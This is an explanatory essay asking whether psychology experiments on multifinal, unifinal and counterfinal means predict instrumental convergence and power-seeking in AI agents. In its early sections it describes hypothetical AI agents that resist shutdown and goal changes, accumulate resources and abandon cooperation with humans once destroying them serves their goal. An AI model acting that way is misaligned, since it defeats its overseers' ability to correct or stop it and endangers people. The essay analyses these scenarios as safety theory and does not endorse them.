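# What human research on multipurpose means predicts about power-seeking in artificial agents

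## Two theories about useful means

In social psychology, a multifinal means is an action, object or resource that serves two or more of a person's goals at once. In the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as getting money or computing power. An agent here is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in whatever way it expects will achieve those goals. Both ideas concern things that serve more than one purpose. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have run experiments on how people choose and judge such things, whereas AI theorists have argued mostly from what a rational agent would have reason to do. The AI argument matters for safety because power helps with almost any goal. If the human findings applied to artificial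 agents, they might indicate when such agents would seek power and when they would not.

A commuter who wants to reach the office by nine, keep fit and save money has three goals. Cycling, taking the bus and calling a taxi are means. Fitness may be a final goal, which the commuter values for its own sake. Reaching the office by nine is an intermediate goal because it matters for protecting a salary, which in turn matters for what it buys. An intermediate goal is therefore also a means to the goal above it. Psychologists would usually call the salary a means, and AI theorists would call the same thing an instrumental goal.

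### Goals and means as a network in the mind

Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002), in *A theory of goal-systems*, proposed that psychologists study motivation with the tools they already used for memory and thought. In their theory, goals and means are mental representations connected by associations in a network. Köpetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, a doctoral dissertation under Kruglanski, explained that facilitative links in such a network help one item bring another to mind, while inhibitory links make the other item harder to think of. Seeing a chocolate magazine can prompt the goal of eating and also remind the reader of a diet. Attention and effort are limited, so whatever a person uses for one goal is unavailable for the others.

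Goals that are active together therefore compete. In an experiment that Köpetz describes, participants solved anagrams, expecting to do a second task afterward. While they worked, the experimenters showed some of them a reminder of the second task too briefly to be noticed. Those participants gave up sooner on the anagrams, solved fewer and reacted less to feedback on their performance. Solving the anagrams was the focal goal, the one a person is explicitly pursuing at the moment. The second task was a background goal, one that is also active and can influence what the person does.

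A means that serves both goals removes the need to sacrifice either. Köpetz's examples are ordinary ones: a laptop lets a traveler get work done and pay the bills on the road, and an audio book lets a driver "read". Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfinality*, sorted means by their links to goals:

- A unifinal means serves only one goal and has no bearing on the others. For the commuter, a bus pass that the employer pays for is a unifinal means of getting to work.
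- A multifinal means serves two or more goals. Cycling gets the commuter to the office and keeps the commuter fit.
- A counterfinal means serves one goal while harming another. A taxi arrives on time and eats into the savings.

These labels describe how a means relates to one person's goals. The same taxi is not counterfinal for a commuter who doesn't want to save money.

Looking for multifinal means is sensible, as Köpetz grants, because it achieves more with the same effort. It interests psychologists because it should make people's choice of means unstable. A person with the same focal goal may favor different means from one hour to the next, depending on which background goals are active. Köpetz's experiments tested a specific form of this prediction, the multifinality constraints effect, in which an added active goal narrows the acceptable means to those that serve both goals.

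### The same resources for very different goals

The argument for instrumental convergence begins with a machine that has one harmless goal, rather than a mind with many competing wishes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, and in the accompanying talk Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess-playing robot as the example. The robot can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Changing its goal would also mean less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play better. Almost any other goal would lead to the same intermediate goals.

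Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard form. It defines instrumental values as convergent if attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a machine's final goals from its high intelligence, but the convergence thesis still offers a way to predict part of its behavior.

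Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt pull that willpower may or may not resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals, yet nobody has a drive to do it. This distinction matters for any comparison with psychology, because convergence is a thesis about what an agent has reason to do, while the experiments on goal systems measure what comes to a person's mind, what the person chooses and how effective a means seems.

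The thesis also has conditions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and an agent without efficient technology may use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them. Competition with equally powerful agents complicates the thesis in ways that Bostrom admitted were poorly understood. However, even an agent with a modest goal may seek many resources. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count, as long as doing so had no downside for it and it had no better use for its time. People accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but Bostrom thought it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a machine outside any social competition would stop at a modest level, because with mature technology raw resources could serve nearly any goal.

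Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that these early statements hardly mention power by name. Later writers made it central. Power here means the ability to reach many different outcomes. Survival counts as a form of power because an agent that no longer exists can reach none. Resources, information and better reasoning all extend what an agent can do. Money, computing power, access rights and influence are resources that help with many possible goals, so they usually add to power. An agent can also gain power in this sense without taking anything from anyone, for example by learning a new skill. The fear of catastrophe is about power over people, which this definition alone does not imply.

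### Several goals in one agent, or one goal in each of many

A means is multifinal if it serves more than one goal of a single agent. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if many different possible agents would have a use for it, even if each agent has only one goal.

A means can be multifinal without being convergent, or convergent without being multifinal. Schumpe and colleagues mention a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth. It is multifinal for a person who wants both, but it is not convergent, because most possible agents have no use for mouthwash. The reverse is true of electricity for three machines adapted from Bostrom's examples: one that calculates the decimals of pi, one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that makes paperclips. Electricity helps all three, so it is convergent across this small group, but no means can be multifinal for any of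 them because each has only one goal. Money is multifinal for most people and also useful to a great many possible agents, which is probably why the two ideas are so easy to confuse.

Tarsney's formal version makes the difference clearer. It represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how desirable it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption about rationality, though one that leaves the content of the goals open. Tarsney models complete ignorance of those goals by making the function random, so that swapping the numbers between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. Something is a convergent instrumental goal, roughly, if an agent with such random goals would more likely than not pursue it. The many goals in this definition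 are possibilities that an observer cannot rule out. They are not active in the agent's mind, where they could compete for attention or affect the choice of means, so the pi machine has no more reason to choose electricity because a paperclip machine could use it too.

The psychology of multifinal means therefore doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal. It could apply to agents with several, which Omohundro also considered. For a chess robot whose designers want it to play checkers as well, he proposed a single utility function that weighs the two games against each other. If each extra game of chess counts 0.6 and each extra game of checkers 0.4, a faster processor that allows ten more games of each is worth 6 + 4 = 10. A chess-only upgrade that allows 15 more games of chess is worth 9, so the robot should choose the processor. If it cared only about chess, with a weight of 1, the processor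 would be worth 10 and the upgrade 15, so it should choose the upgrade.

Simple addition therefore produces a preference for multifinal means, without any human psychology. Psychologists have reported two ways in which people depart from this sum. Under the dilution effect, the processor would seem worse for chess because it also helps with checkers. Under goal shielding, the robot would stop considering checkers while it was busy with chess. Any distinctively human prediction has to come from departures like these.

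*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios treat an agent as a unitary optimizer with one overriding goal. It argues that humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function and rely on trade-offs, compromises and partly random choices. It adds that truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible, and that its training texts express a great diversity of human goals. This does not seem enough to refute convergence, since a utility function can contain any number of goals and resources may help with most of them. The objection does identify the kind of agent to which the human research could apply, one whose goals compete for control instead of being added up in a fixed way. Whether present or future AI agents are like that is an empirical question, which an analogy with evolution cannot settle.

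### What would help, what an agent will pursue, and at whose expense

The term "instrumental convergence" often covers three claims. The first is that a resource would help an agent reach its goal. The second is that the agent will pursue the resource. The third and strongest is that the agent will pursue it even at the expense of others.

Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's website, moves from the claim that a means would help an agent to something close to the claim that the agent will pursue it: if more resources would help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. That "should" holds only if the benefits of getting them outweigh the drawbacks and the agent has nothing else at stake. Bostrom's definition takes the same step with the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates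 the two claims and adds a far stronger one, that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In goal systems theory, robbery is a counterfinal means, one that serves some goals but harms others. Thorstad is glad, though, to get money from a monthly salary. So an agent with several goals may pursue a broadly useful resource by one route and refuse another, and we can't infer from the refusal how useful it finds the resource.

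Having several goals is not enough to produce that restraint. Omohundro's robot would take resources without caring whom it hurt, and giving it a second goal, such as playing checkers, would not make it gentler. Harming people has to set back at least one of the robot's goals, and that goal has to weigh enough to change the decision. Bostrom describes an agent that calculates pi and cooperates with humans until it expects to get more decimals by destroying them. It values cooperation only as a means, so it loses nothing it values when it stops cooperating.

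A few researchers have applied the psychology of multiple goals to machines. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) cites the finding that people look for situations that advance as many of their goals as possible, and argues that an autonomous agent with conflicting goals needs a way to rank them. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) adds that options serving several goals may be rare, and that people choose them less often when one goal stands out. Both papers deal with how a single agent should manage its own goals. No published work appears to have used the research on multifinal means to predict which agents would seek power, or when. For now, any such prediction has to be inferred from two separate literatures, one of which is based on experiments with only human participants.

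## How several active goals narrow the choice of means

In the multifinality constraints effect, bringing a second goal to mind narrows the set of means a person finds acceptable for the first. Means that serve both goals keep their appeal, while the others lose theirs. Köpetz gives the example of buying a car. Any working car provides transportation, but fewer cars are also affordable, fewer of those look good to the buyer, and fewer still are also safe and reliable.

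Car buyers usually know their requirements, but Köpetz's hypothesis also covers background goals that a person may not be aware of, which a word, an object or the thought of a friend can activate. Narrowing the set of means may lower the chance of reaching the focal goal if none of the remaining means is certain to work. People also don't have to look for a single means that serves all their goals. A diner who wants pleasure and good health can give up one of them, or order a rich appetizer followed by a healthy main course.

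### Lunch with other things to do

Köpetz tested the basic effect on 38 male students who had come to the student union at the University of Maryland for lunch, so lunch was their focal goal. The study excluded women because Köpetz expected many of them to have a standing concern with dieting that would drive their choices regardless of their other goals. One group listed three things they still planned to do that day, and the other listed three things they had already done. Both groups named similar activities, such as classes, studying and going to the gym. Köpetz assumed that a finished goal no longer motivates people, so only the first group had active background goals.

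The students then each chose the foods they wanted for lunch from a list of 20. Beforehand, 49 other students had rated how easily and quickly they could get various foods at the union's food court. Ten of the listed foods, including tacos and fries, had scored high. The other ten, including salmon and crab cakes, had scored low, and students would generally have had to go elsewhere on campus for them. Köpetz treated the easy-to-get foods as multifinal because a quick lunch leaves time for other things.

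Students who had listed unfinished activities chose an average of 3.57 easy-to-get foods and 1.57 hard-to-get foods. Those who had listed finished activities chose 4.44 and 4.16, with no significant preference for either kind. Köpetz assigned the students to the groups at random, so both groups probably had equally busy afternoons ahead, but only the first group had just been thinking about what they still had to do.

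The pattern mostly fits the theory. The reminder cut the number of hard-to-get foods the students chose by 62 percent, as the theory predicts. The number of easy-to-get foods also fell by about 20 percent, which the theory does not predict, because those foods served both goals. Perhaps thinking about the afternoon also reduced the students' interest in food generally. Easy-to-get foods still rose from about half of all the foods chosen to about 70 percent.

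### When the goals share many means, some or none

If narrowing comes from a search for common means, it should depend on how many common means there are. Köpetz's second study tested this with "being healthy" as the focal goal. In a preliminary survey, 40 students listed 30 activities that help a person stay healthy, such as sleeping well and managing stress, and named other goals of theirs that shared many, few or no means with being healthy. Another 30 students rated how useful each activity was for each goal on a seven-point scale, and Köpetz counted an activity as shared if its rating for the other goal was above the midpoint. "Being in shape" shared 29 of the 30 activities with being healthy, "doing well in school" shared 20, and "drinking alcohol" shared none.

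In the main experiment, 104 participants first rated how important being healthy was to them, which made health the focal goal. The 30 activities then appeared on a screen one by one, and participants pressed a key to indicate whether they were doing each activity or planned to do it soon. Before each activity, a word flashed for 40 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to identify it. Depending on the group, the words related to fitness ("figure"), school ("exam") or alcohol ("beer"). A control group saw neutral words such as "table".

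| Background goal | Activities shared with being healthy | Activities chosen | Expected if participants kept only shared activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 22.46 | – |
| Being in shape | 29 of 30 | 22.21 | 21.7 |
| Doing well in school | 20 of 30 | 18.45 | 15.0 |
| Drinking alcohol | 0 of 30 | 21.46 | 0 |

The last column shows a simple benchmark. The control group chose about three quarters of the activities, so an equally willing group that considered only the shared activities would have chosen about three quarters of those.

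The choice of means narrows most when only some of the means to the focal goal also serve the background goal, because a person who wants both has to drop the rest. When almost every means serves both goals, there is hardly anything to drop. When none does, the person gives up looking for a common means, suppresses the background goal and goes back to the full set. Köpetz calls this relation curvilinear.

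A reaction-time test gave some support to the last step. Participants in the alcohol group took 572 milliseconds to recognize alcohol-related words after a flashed word about health, compared with 552 after a neutral word. The other groups showed no such slowing. The slowing is a sign of goal shielding, but it was small and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The middle case matters most for the theory, and the narrowing there was only partial. Participants with school in the background chose about four fewer activities than the control group, whereas choosing only from the overlap would have meant between seven and eight fewer. They apparently still chose some activities that did little for their schoolwork. So the overlap seems to influence people's choices without strictly limiting them.

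Köpetz used the curve to argue against the simpler explanation that a second goal merely distracts people. There is no obvious reason why thoughts of school should distract students more than thoughts of fitness or beer, yet only the school words reduced the number of activities much. The argument is reasonable, but the goals it compares differ in more than their overlap. Köpetz concedes that drinking alcohol is more concrete than doing well in school or being in shape. It may be a means to getting high rather than a goal itself. The words about alcohol may then have had little effect because they activated no goal of comparable strength, so participants had nothing to suppress and no search to give up.

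Another problem with the alcohol condition is that one of the 30 healthy activities was to drink less alcohol, so the goal in that condition conflicted with at least one activity instead of merely not being served by it. A cleaner test would keep the same two goals and vary how many of the available means serve both.

Köpetz also checked how useful the chosen activities were for each group's background goal. The average ratings were 4.75 for being in shape, 4.55 for doing well in school and 3.73 for drinking alcohol. The low rating for alcohol proves little, because the raters hadn't found any of the 30 activities useful for drinking. Comparing the school group with the control group would have been more informative, but Köpetz does not report that comparison. If students were looking for common means, the school group should have chosen activities more useful for schoolwork than the control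 group did.

The participants pressed keys to describe their own lives, and whether a student takes vitamins or goes to the gym is partly a matter of fact that a flashed word can't change. Köpetz reasoned that an active goal makes the activities that serve it easier to think of, and so more likely to be chosen. If so, flashing the word "exam" may have influenced which habits and plans came to mind more than which ones the students would have found acceptable.

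### Whether a means must help or only do no harm

Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011), in *The multifinality constraints effect*, reported five experiments in which people chose means or came up with their own. Activating several goals again restricted the acceptable means to those that benefited "(or at least, did not harm)" all the active goals, so a means did not have to benefit every goal to remain acceptable. According to the article, the effect is weaker when the relations between the goals make multifinal means harder to find, and when the focal goal is more important, because it then suppresses the competing goals.

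That qualification allows two versions of the effect. In the strict version, people accept only multifinal means, which serve both goals. In the lenient version, they reject only counterfinal means. A bus pass has no bearing on fitness, so the commuter who wants to get to work and keep fit could accept it under the lenient version but not the strict one.

The difference bears on whether the effect is specific to human psychology. Once Omohundro's robot cares about checkers as well as chess, it prefers the processor to the chess-only upgrade. But if somebody also offers it the upgrade for free, it should take it, because it still values more chess. An agent that simply adds up values therefore has no reason to reject a free means just because it doesn't help with a second goal, though it does have a reason to reject one that damages that goal enough.

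The lunch results fit both versions. Hard-to-get foods take time, which makes them counterfinal for a student with things to do, but a student who merely weighed benefits against drawbacks would avoid them too. The health study seems to support the strict version better, since its list included activities such as drinking milk and washing hands, which could hardly interfere with schoolwork. But the list also included joining a team and going out more, which could interfere, and Köpetz does not break down which activities the school group passed over. Nearly every activity also takes some effort, so a student who suddenly has two goals may sensibly drop an activity that helps with only one of them.

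So the narrowing may just be an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. The more distinctive claim in this research is that a brief reminder can change which goals people weigh. Students with similar afternoons ahead wanted different lunches depending on what they had just written down. An ideal planner who always kept the whole day in mind would choose the same lunch with or without the reminder.

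Fernandez and Kruglanski (2019), in *The Psychology of Multiple Goal Pursuit*, still discuss the effect as part of the theory of how consumers choose. This is some evidence that researchers in this tradition still accept the effect, but it is not an independent replication.

### Choices that people explain by their focal goal

Background goals can also influence a choice without the chooser knowing it. Köpetz describes a study in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked passersby in a department store to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people strongly favored the ones on the right and justified their choices by the quality of the stockings. Köpetz suggests that they also wanted to get on with their shopping. Americans tend to scan from left to right, so they inspected the stockings on the right last, and choosing those completed the task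 quickly. In a follow-up by Chun and others that Köpetz describes, the preference for the right appeared when participants were under time pressure and disappeared when the instructions stressed accuracy.

Chun and Kruglanski gave more detailed examples in a chapter of Kardes (2005), *Applying Social Cognition To Consumer focused Strategy*. In the spring of 2001, the University of Maryland's basketball team reached the semifinals of the national college tournament, and vandalism broke out near the campus after it lost. The experimenters had some students recall the team's success, which made them proud of their university, and had others recall the vandalism, which made them ashamed. In a seemingly unrelated study, the students then felt two patches of fabric and chose the more durable one. The patches were of the same material, but one was red, the university's color, and the other was purple.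 Most of the proud students chose red, and the tendency reversed among the ashamed students. When asked to explain their choice, students cited durability, with remarks such as "The red is stiffer". None of them gave the color or their feelings about the university as a reason.

The focal goal gave no reason to prefer either of the identical patches, so any slight influence could decide the choice. A second experiment described in the chapter, run after the attacks of September 11, 2001, removed the tie. Participants wrote about either the Americans who had volunteered at the site in New York or the possibility that an American was behind the anthrax cases that followed. Writing about the volunteers made participants identify more with their country. All participants then looked for the tastiest of three colas: Coke, Pepsi, and a supermarket brand called Shoppers. Most participants in a pilot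 study had seen Coke as the typical American brand.

All the bottles actually contained Shoppers cola, diluted to different degrees. When the Shoppers bottle held four parts water to one part cola and the Coke and Pepsi bottles were half water, the latter two tasted equally good. Most participants who had written about volunteers then chose Coke, and most who had written about anthrax chose Pepsi. When the Shoppers bottle held undiluted cola, participants chose it whatever they had written about. The background goal worked as a tiebreaker and did not override the focal goal. But pure cola tastes much better than a half-and-half mixture, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would give up a slightly better taste for a more patriotic brand.

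*Multifinality in Implicit Choice* (Chun, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues, 2011) reported five experiments on this kind of influence. In the first two, background goals of different types affected choices that people said they were making for the focal goal. The third matched the cola result in that background goals had no effect when the options that served them undermined the focal goal.

In the fourth experiment, Chun and colleagues found that a background goal no longer favored the multifinal option once people had satisfied that goal by a different means. This helps rule out the possibility that pride in the university simply makes its color look nicer, with no goal involved, because that preference should persist even after people have expressed their pride in some other way. The result parallels the lunch study, in which activities the students had already finished did not lead them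 to prefer quick food. The fifth experiment used three kinds of control groups to separate the influences of the two goals. Each goal affected choices when it was present alone, and choices shifted toward the option that served both goals when both were present.

Whether people sacrifice the focal goal for versatility probably depends on the person. Chun and Kruglanski's chapter also covers studies of people with a high need for cognitive closure, a strong desire for definite answers that they won't have to revisit. They were more willing to buy a good camera with several functions than a very good camera with only one. They were also more likely than others to choose a versatile cell phone over a much cheaper one with equally good reception. The functions in these studies were in plain view, so the results concern deliberate trade-offs rather than unnoticed influences like those in the fabric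 experiment.

### What people chose, and how much of it

Participants in these experiments mostly selected from a set of options, such as foods on a list, activities on a screen, or two patches of fabric. The students could choose another food without having to fetch it or pay for it. Nobody could stockpile anything, and no experiment found that people with more active goals went on to gather more resources.

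This limits what the effect can contribute to a theory of power-seeking. A person who becomes pickier about means may well keep the broadly useful ones. Money serves so many goals that adding one more will seldom make it unacceptable, while more specialized means drop out. Broadly useful resources would then make up a larger share of the means the person is willing to use, as easy-to-get foods did at lunch. But the effect gives no reason to expect the person to want a larger amount of those resources.

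Some findings on need for closure suggest that people who prefer multifinal means sometimes own less. When Chun and Kruglanski asked people what they washed with, men with a high need for closure were likely to use a single soap for face and body, while men with a low need tended to use two products. Most women used two products regardless of their need for closure. In another survey, people with a high need for closure listed more goals they wanted to achieve with a computer than people with a low need did, but they didn't use computers more often or for longer each day.

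## Why a means that serves many goals can look weaker for each

People may like a means because it serves several goals, but knowing that it serves the others can make it look less effective for each one. *The Dilution Model* (Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski, 2007) reports experiments on this dilution effect. *Two birds, one stone?* (Pocheptsova, Petersen and Etkin, 2015) describes one in which all the participants considered aerobic exercise as a way to avoid heart disease, and some also learned that it helps maintain healthy bones. Those participants judged exercise less effective against heart disease than the others did, although nothing they had learned about bones implied that it does less for the heart.

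The proposed explanation comes from memory research on the fan effect, in which each of a concept's connections becomes weaker as the concept gains more of them. Schumpe and colleagues apply this to goals and means. A means seems effective for a goal partly because people closely associate the two. If the total strength of a means's associations is roughly constant, a new link to bone health must weaken the existing link to heart health.

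Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by strengthening the association between a means and an additional goal. Participants then rated the means as less effective for the original goal. In another experiment, participants listed things they could accomplish in a library. Those who also listed two goals they could not accomplish there rated going to the library as more useful than the others did. Thinking about what they couldn't do there apparently made the library's connection to the goals they could accomplish seem more distinctive.

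Dilution also depends on how different the goals seem. A shared means seemed less effective when Zhang and colleagues asked people to think about how two goals differed than when they asked them to think about what the goals had in common. The means and the goals were the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain as a conclusion about the means.

Pocheptsova and colleagues found that mood could affect how useful people think a means is for several goals at once. In their first experiment, 116 people thought about their goals of achieving success, enjoying life and becoming better people, and then listed products or activities that would help. Participants who had first responded to cheerful words rated their own lists at 4.98 out of 7 for pursuing several goals at once, compared with 6.00 for those who had responded to gloomy words. When the instructions asked participants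 to focus on similarities between the goals, the order reversed, to 5.62 after cheerful words and 4.82 after gloomy ones. The researchers suggest that a good mood strengthens people's existing focus, which for conflicting goals is usually on their differences. The results support the idea that differences between goals matter, but because the ratings concern usefulness for several goals together, they don't show that a means loses effectiveness for any single goal.

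### Total value against strength

If dilution were the whole story, people would avoid multifinal means, but they often prefer them. Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, a master's thesis supervised by Kruglanski, describes the choice of means in terms of value and expectancy. Value is how much a goal matters to the person, and expectancy is how likely the person thinks the means is to achieve it. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the two for each goal and add up the results:

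total value = sum over active goals of (value of the goal × expected success of the means)

Suppose the commuter values getting to work on time at 10 and keeping fit at 4. The bus serves only the first goal, with an expected success of 0.9, so its total value is 10 × 0.9 = 9. Cycling serves both goals, but the commuter expects a success of only 0.7 for each. If both goals are active, cycling has a total value of 10 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.7 = 9.8, which is higher than the bus's. If the commuter is thinking only about work, cycling has a value of 7, which is lower than the bus's.

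The lower expected success reduces cycling's score on the first goal by 2 points, so fitness has to contribute more than 2 points to make up for it. At an expected success of 0.7, fitness needs a value of about 2.9 or more. A background goal can therefore be active and still matter too little to change the choice.

The example also shows that dilution can't be as severe as a literal reading of the constant total suggests. If an expected success of 0.9 were split equally between the commuter's two goals, cycling would score 10 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.45 = 6.3. Even if fitness were worth 10, cycling would only tie with the bus at 9, so a multifinal means could never be the better choice unless the second goal were worth more than the first. But people do choose multifinal means, and a phone with 50 functions doesn't seem nearly useless for making calls. Either the total strength of the associations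 grows somewhat as goals are added, or expected success falls more slowly than the associations weaken.

Some evidence that people value multifinal means more comes from consumer research. *How the environment evokes actions that lead to different goals* (2023) describes a study in which people were more willing to buy a mobile phone if it also had an environmentally friendly function, such as solar charging. It cites Orehek and colleagues (2012) for the claim that multifinal means have greater overall value, while other researchers cite the same work for the claim that additional goals make a means seem less effective. Both claims can be true, because a judgment of total value counts every active goal, whereas a judgment of effectiveness concerns one goal at a time. Price (2016), in *Highly Restrictive Goals Turn Temptations into Multifinal Means*, describes the same trade-off, with a unifinal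 means seeming more effective and a multifinal one more valuable.

The theory predicts that people will rely more on total value when several goals are active, and more on the strength of a single association when only one is. Their confidence in reaching a goal may matter too. *Beyond Goal Commitment* (Bélanger, Schumpe and colleagues, 2016) found that people with higher expectations of achieving their goal also tended to see multifinal means as more effective for it, even after accounting for their commitment. Perhaps people who expect to succeed worry less about whether a multifinal means is strong enough.

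### Where dilution did not appear

In 2021, researchers tested the theory on romantic relationships. A partner can serve many goals, such as companionship, emotional support and help with a career, and is therefore a "multifinal means" in the theory's terms. The researchers expected that people with only one goal prominent in their minds would see a partner who served many goals as less helpful for that one and feel less satisfied with the relationship. They varied how many goals were prominent in participants' minds and found no support for this dilution effect.

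This result counts against treating dilution as a general law of how minds store goals and means. If the effect came only from the number of links, it should apply to partners as well as to exercise. The result doesn't refute the exercise experiment, though, because people know their partners far better than they know the medical benefits of exercise, and a brief prompt may do little to change an opinion formed over years.

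Klein's first study contains another comparison that fails to show dilution, although Klein designed it to test something else. The 262 students in the study read about three medicines for the same illness, all described as sufficiently effective. One had no further description, another was also cheap and easy to get, which made it multifinal, and the third was expensive and hard to get. The students rated how effective a patient would probably think each medicine was. According to the dilution hypothesis, the cheap medicine should have scored lower than the one with no further description. The two scored about the same in two of the three presentation orders, and the cheap one scored higher when it came first.

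The comparison is imperfect. A hundred of the students indicated that the medicine without further information must lie between the other two in price or availability, so they weren't treating it as unrelated to those goals. A low price also may not dilute a medicine's association with health as a second medical benefit would. Still, a means that served two additional goals did not look any weaker for the main one.

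Dilution also occurs when many means serve one goal, the reverse of the exercise experiment. *Diluting Identity*, a thesis on why people identify with groups, treats a group as a means to a member's goals. In two of its studies, people identified less with a group when they could think of several others that served the same goal. A person with many options may therefore value each one less, even if each serves only one goal.

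### Means that look effective because they do harm

If serving a second goal makes a means seem weaker for the first, harming a second goal might make it seem stronger. In what Schumpe and colleagues call the counterfinality effect, the more a means harms an alternative goal, the more effective it seems for the focal goal. Under the constant-total principle, a negative link leaves room for a stronger positive one. If the links had to add up to 1, for example, a link of –0.2 to comfort would allow a link of 1.2 to health.

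Klein made a similar prediction, based on a theory of how people explain behavior. The psychologist Harold Kelley had proposed that when something happens despite an obstacle, observers infer that its cause must have been especially powerful. Klein suggested that people also reason this way in advance, inferring that a treatment must work very well if anyone would consider it despite its drawbacks.

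Klein's medicine study fits this prediction. The students rated the expensive, hard-to-get medicine as the most effective of the three. Klein ran the study just after the swine flu outbreak of April 2009 and told some students that the medicines treated swine flu and others that they treated the common cold. Swine flu, the more serious illness, did not make the expensive medicine seem more effective, but it did make more students choose it. Students also saw taking the expensive medicine as more reasonable for swine flu than for a cold, though still less reasonable than taking either of the other two.

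Even so, only 90 students chose the costly medicine, while about two thirds of the whole group chose the cheap one. The formula fits this result if it also subtracts the harm a means does to other goals. Suppose curing the illness is worth 10, and the expected success is 0.9 for the costly medicine and 0.8 for the cheap one. The costly medicine then gains one point on the main goal, but it loses more than that on other goals if money and time matter at all seriously to the student. If the cure is worth 30, the same difference is worth three points. Klein argued that goal shielding would also reduce the loss.

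Schumpe and colleagues reported five studies of their own:

| Participants | Means and the harm it did | Main result for perceived effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 96 people with tattoos | Getting tattooed; pain | More remembered pain went with higher effectiveness (correlation 0.42) |
| 49 students | Mouthwash against sore throats; burning | The burning version seemed more effective |
| 200 adults | Mouthwash against bad breath; burning | Same direction, but a weak effect (correlation 0.14) |
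| 144 adults | Fitness program; pain | Pain raised ratings mainly among people who valued both fitness and comfort |
| 203 people with tattoos | Getting tattooed; harm to a goal they named themselves | No overall effect; a positive effect only when both goals were important |

In the mouthwash studies, some participants saw a label with the slogan "It burns – but it kills the germs", while others saw one promising no burn and the same protection. People who have suffered for something often persuade themselves that it was worth it, which could explain the first tattoo study. This is less likely to explain the mouthwash results, because those participants had only read about the product and had no suffering to justify.

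The effects were also smaller and less consistent than the theory's general statement suggests. Schumpe and colleagues acknowledge that the first two studies may have had too few participants. In the larger mouthwash study, people who saw the burning version thought the product slightly more effective but didn't like it more, perhaps because the prospect of burning put them off. In the last study, the amount of harm had almost no relation to perceived effectiveness across the whole group, but the effect did appear among people who considered both their reason for getting tattooed and the harmed goal important. Schumpe and colleagues had predicted this pattern, and they found a similar one in the fitness study.

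Klein's second study did not support the prediction. In an online survey, 65 people named one of their own goals, a means to it, and other goals that the means harmed or did not affect. In the laboratory, Klein reminded some of them of the harmed goal and others of the unaffected one. The reminder of harm did not significantly change how effective the means seemed, but it did make the means seem more extreme, with an average rating of 1.95 out of 7 compared with 1.52. Klein points out that nearly all the participants were already highly committed to their goals, which left little room for their commitment to increase. But the result suggests that thinking about the harm a means does can also make people more reluctant to use it.

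### The same forbidden product, with opposite predictions

Forbidden products pose a difficulty for the theory. In 1972, Dade County, Florida, banned detergents containing phosphates, and some residents smuggled them in from neighboring counties. A researcher later asked people how well phosphate detergents cleaned clothes, and residents of Miami, where the ban applied, rated them higher than residents of Tampa, where it did not. Schumpe and colleagues count the forbidden detergent as a counterfinal means, so their theory predicts that it will seem more effective.

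Price treats a forbidden product as multifinal instead. When a strict diet rules out brownies, eating one satisfies the desire for something tasty and also restores a sense of freedom. The brownie should become more desirable but seem less effective for either goal. In Price's first study, some people read that they were "simply not allowed" to eat processed food, and others that it was better not to. The wording didn't change how effective or desirable they found products such as Pop-Tarts, but it also didn't make the rule feel stricter, so the study couldn't test the hypothesis. Two later studies supported it. Under a strict rule but not a lenient one, tempting foods seemed less effective than the foods the diet recommended, and people wanted forbidden temptations more than permitted ones.

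A forbidden product can reasonably be called either multifinal or counterfinal, because breaking a rule can serve one goal while harming another. The theory then predicts both a decrease and an increase in perceived effectiveness, but not which will be larger. To make a firm prediction, researchers would first have to measure which goals a person associates with the product and whether the person thinks it helps or harms each one.

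### When a general tool really is worse

Some of these judgments may be sensible inferences rather than effects of a limited supply of association. Sofa beds are often worse to sit on than sofas and worse to sleep on than beds, because the designer has to compromise. Someone who has owned a few such products may reasonably expect other multipurpose products to do each job less well. People may also reasonably treat discomfort as a sign of effectiveness, since strong antiseptics often sting and demanding workouts often hurt. Of the 90 students who chose Klein's expensive medicine, 14 explained that its price or scarcity implied better quality or materials.

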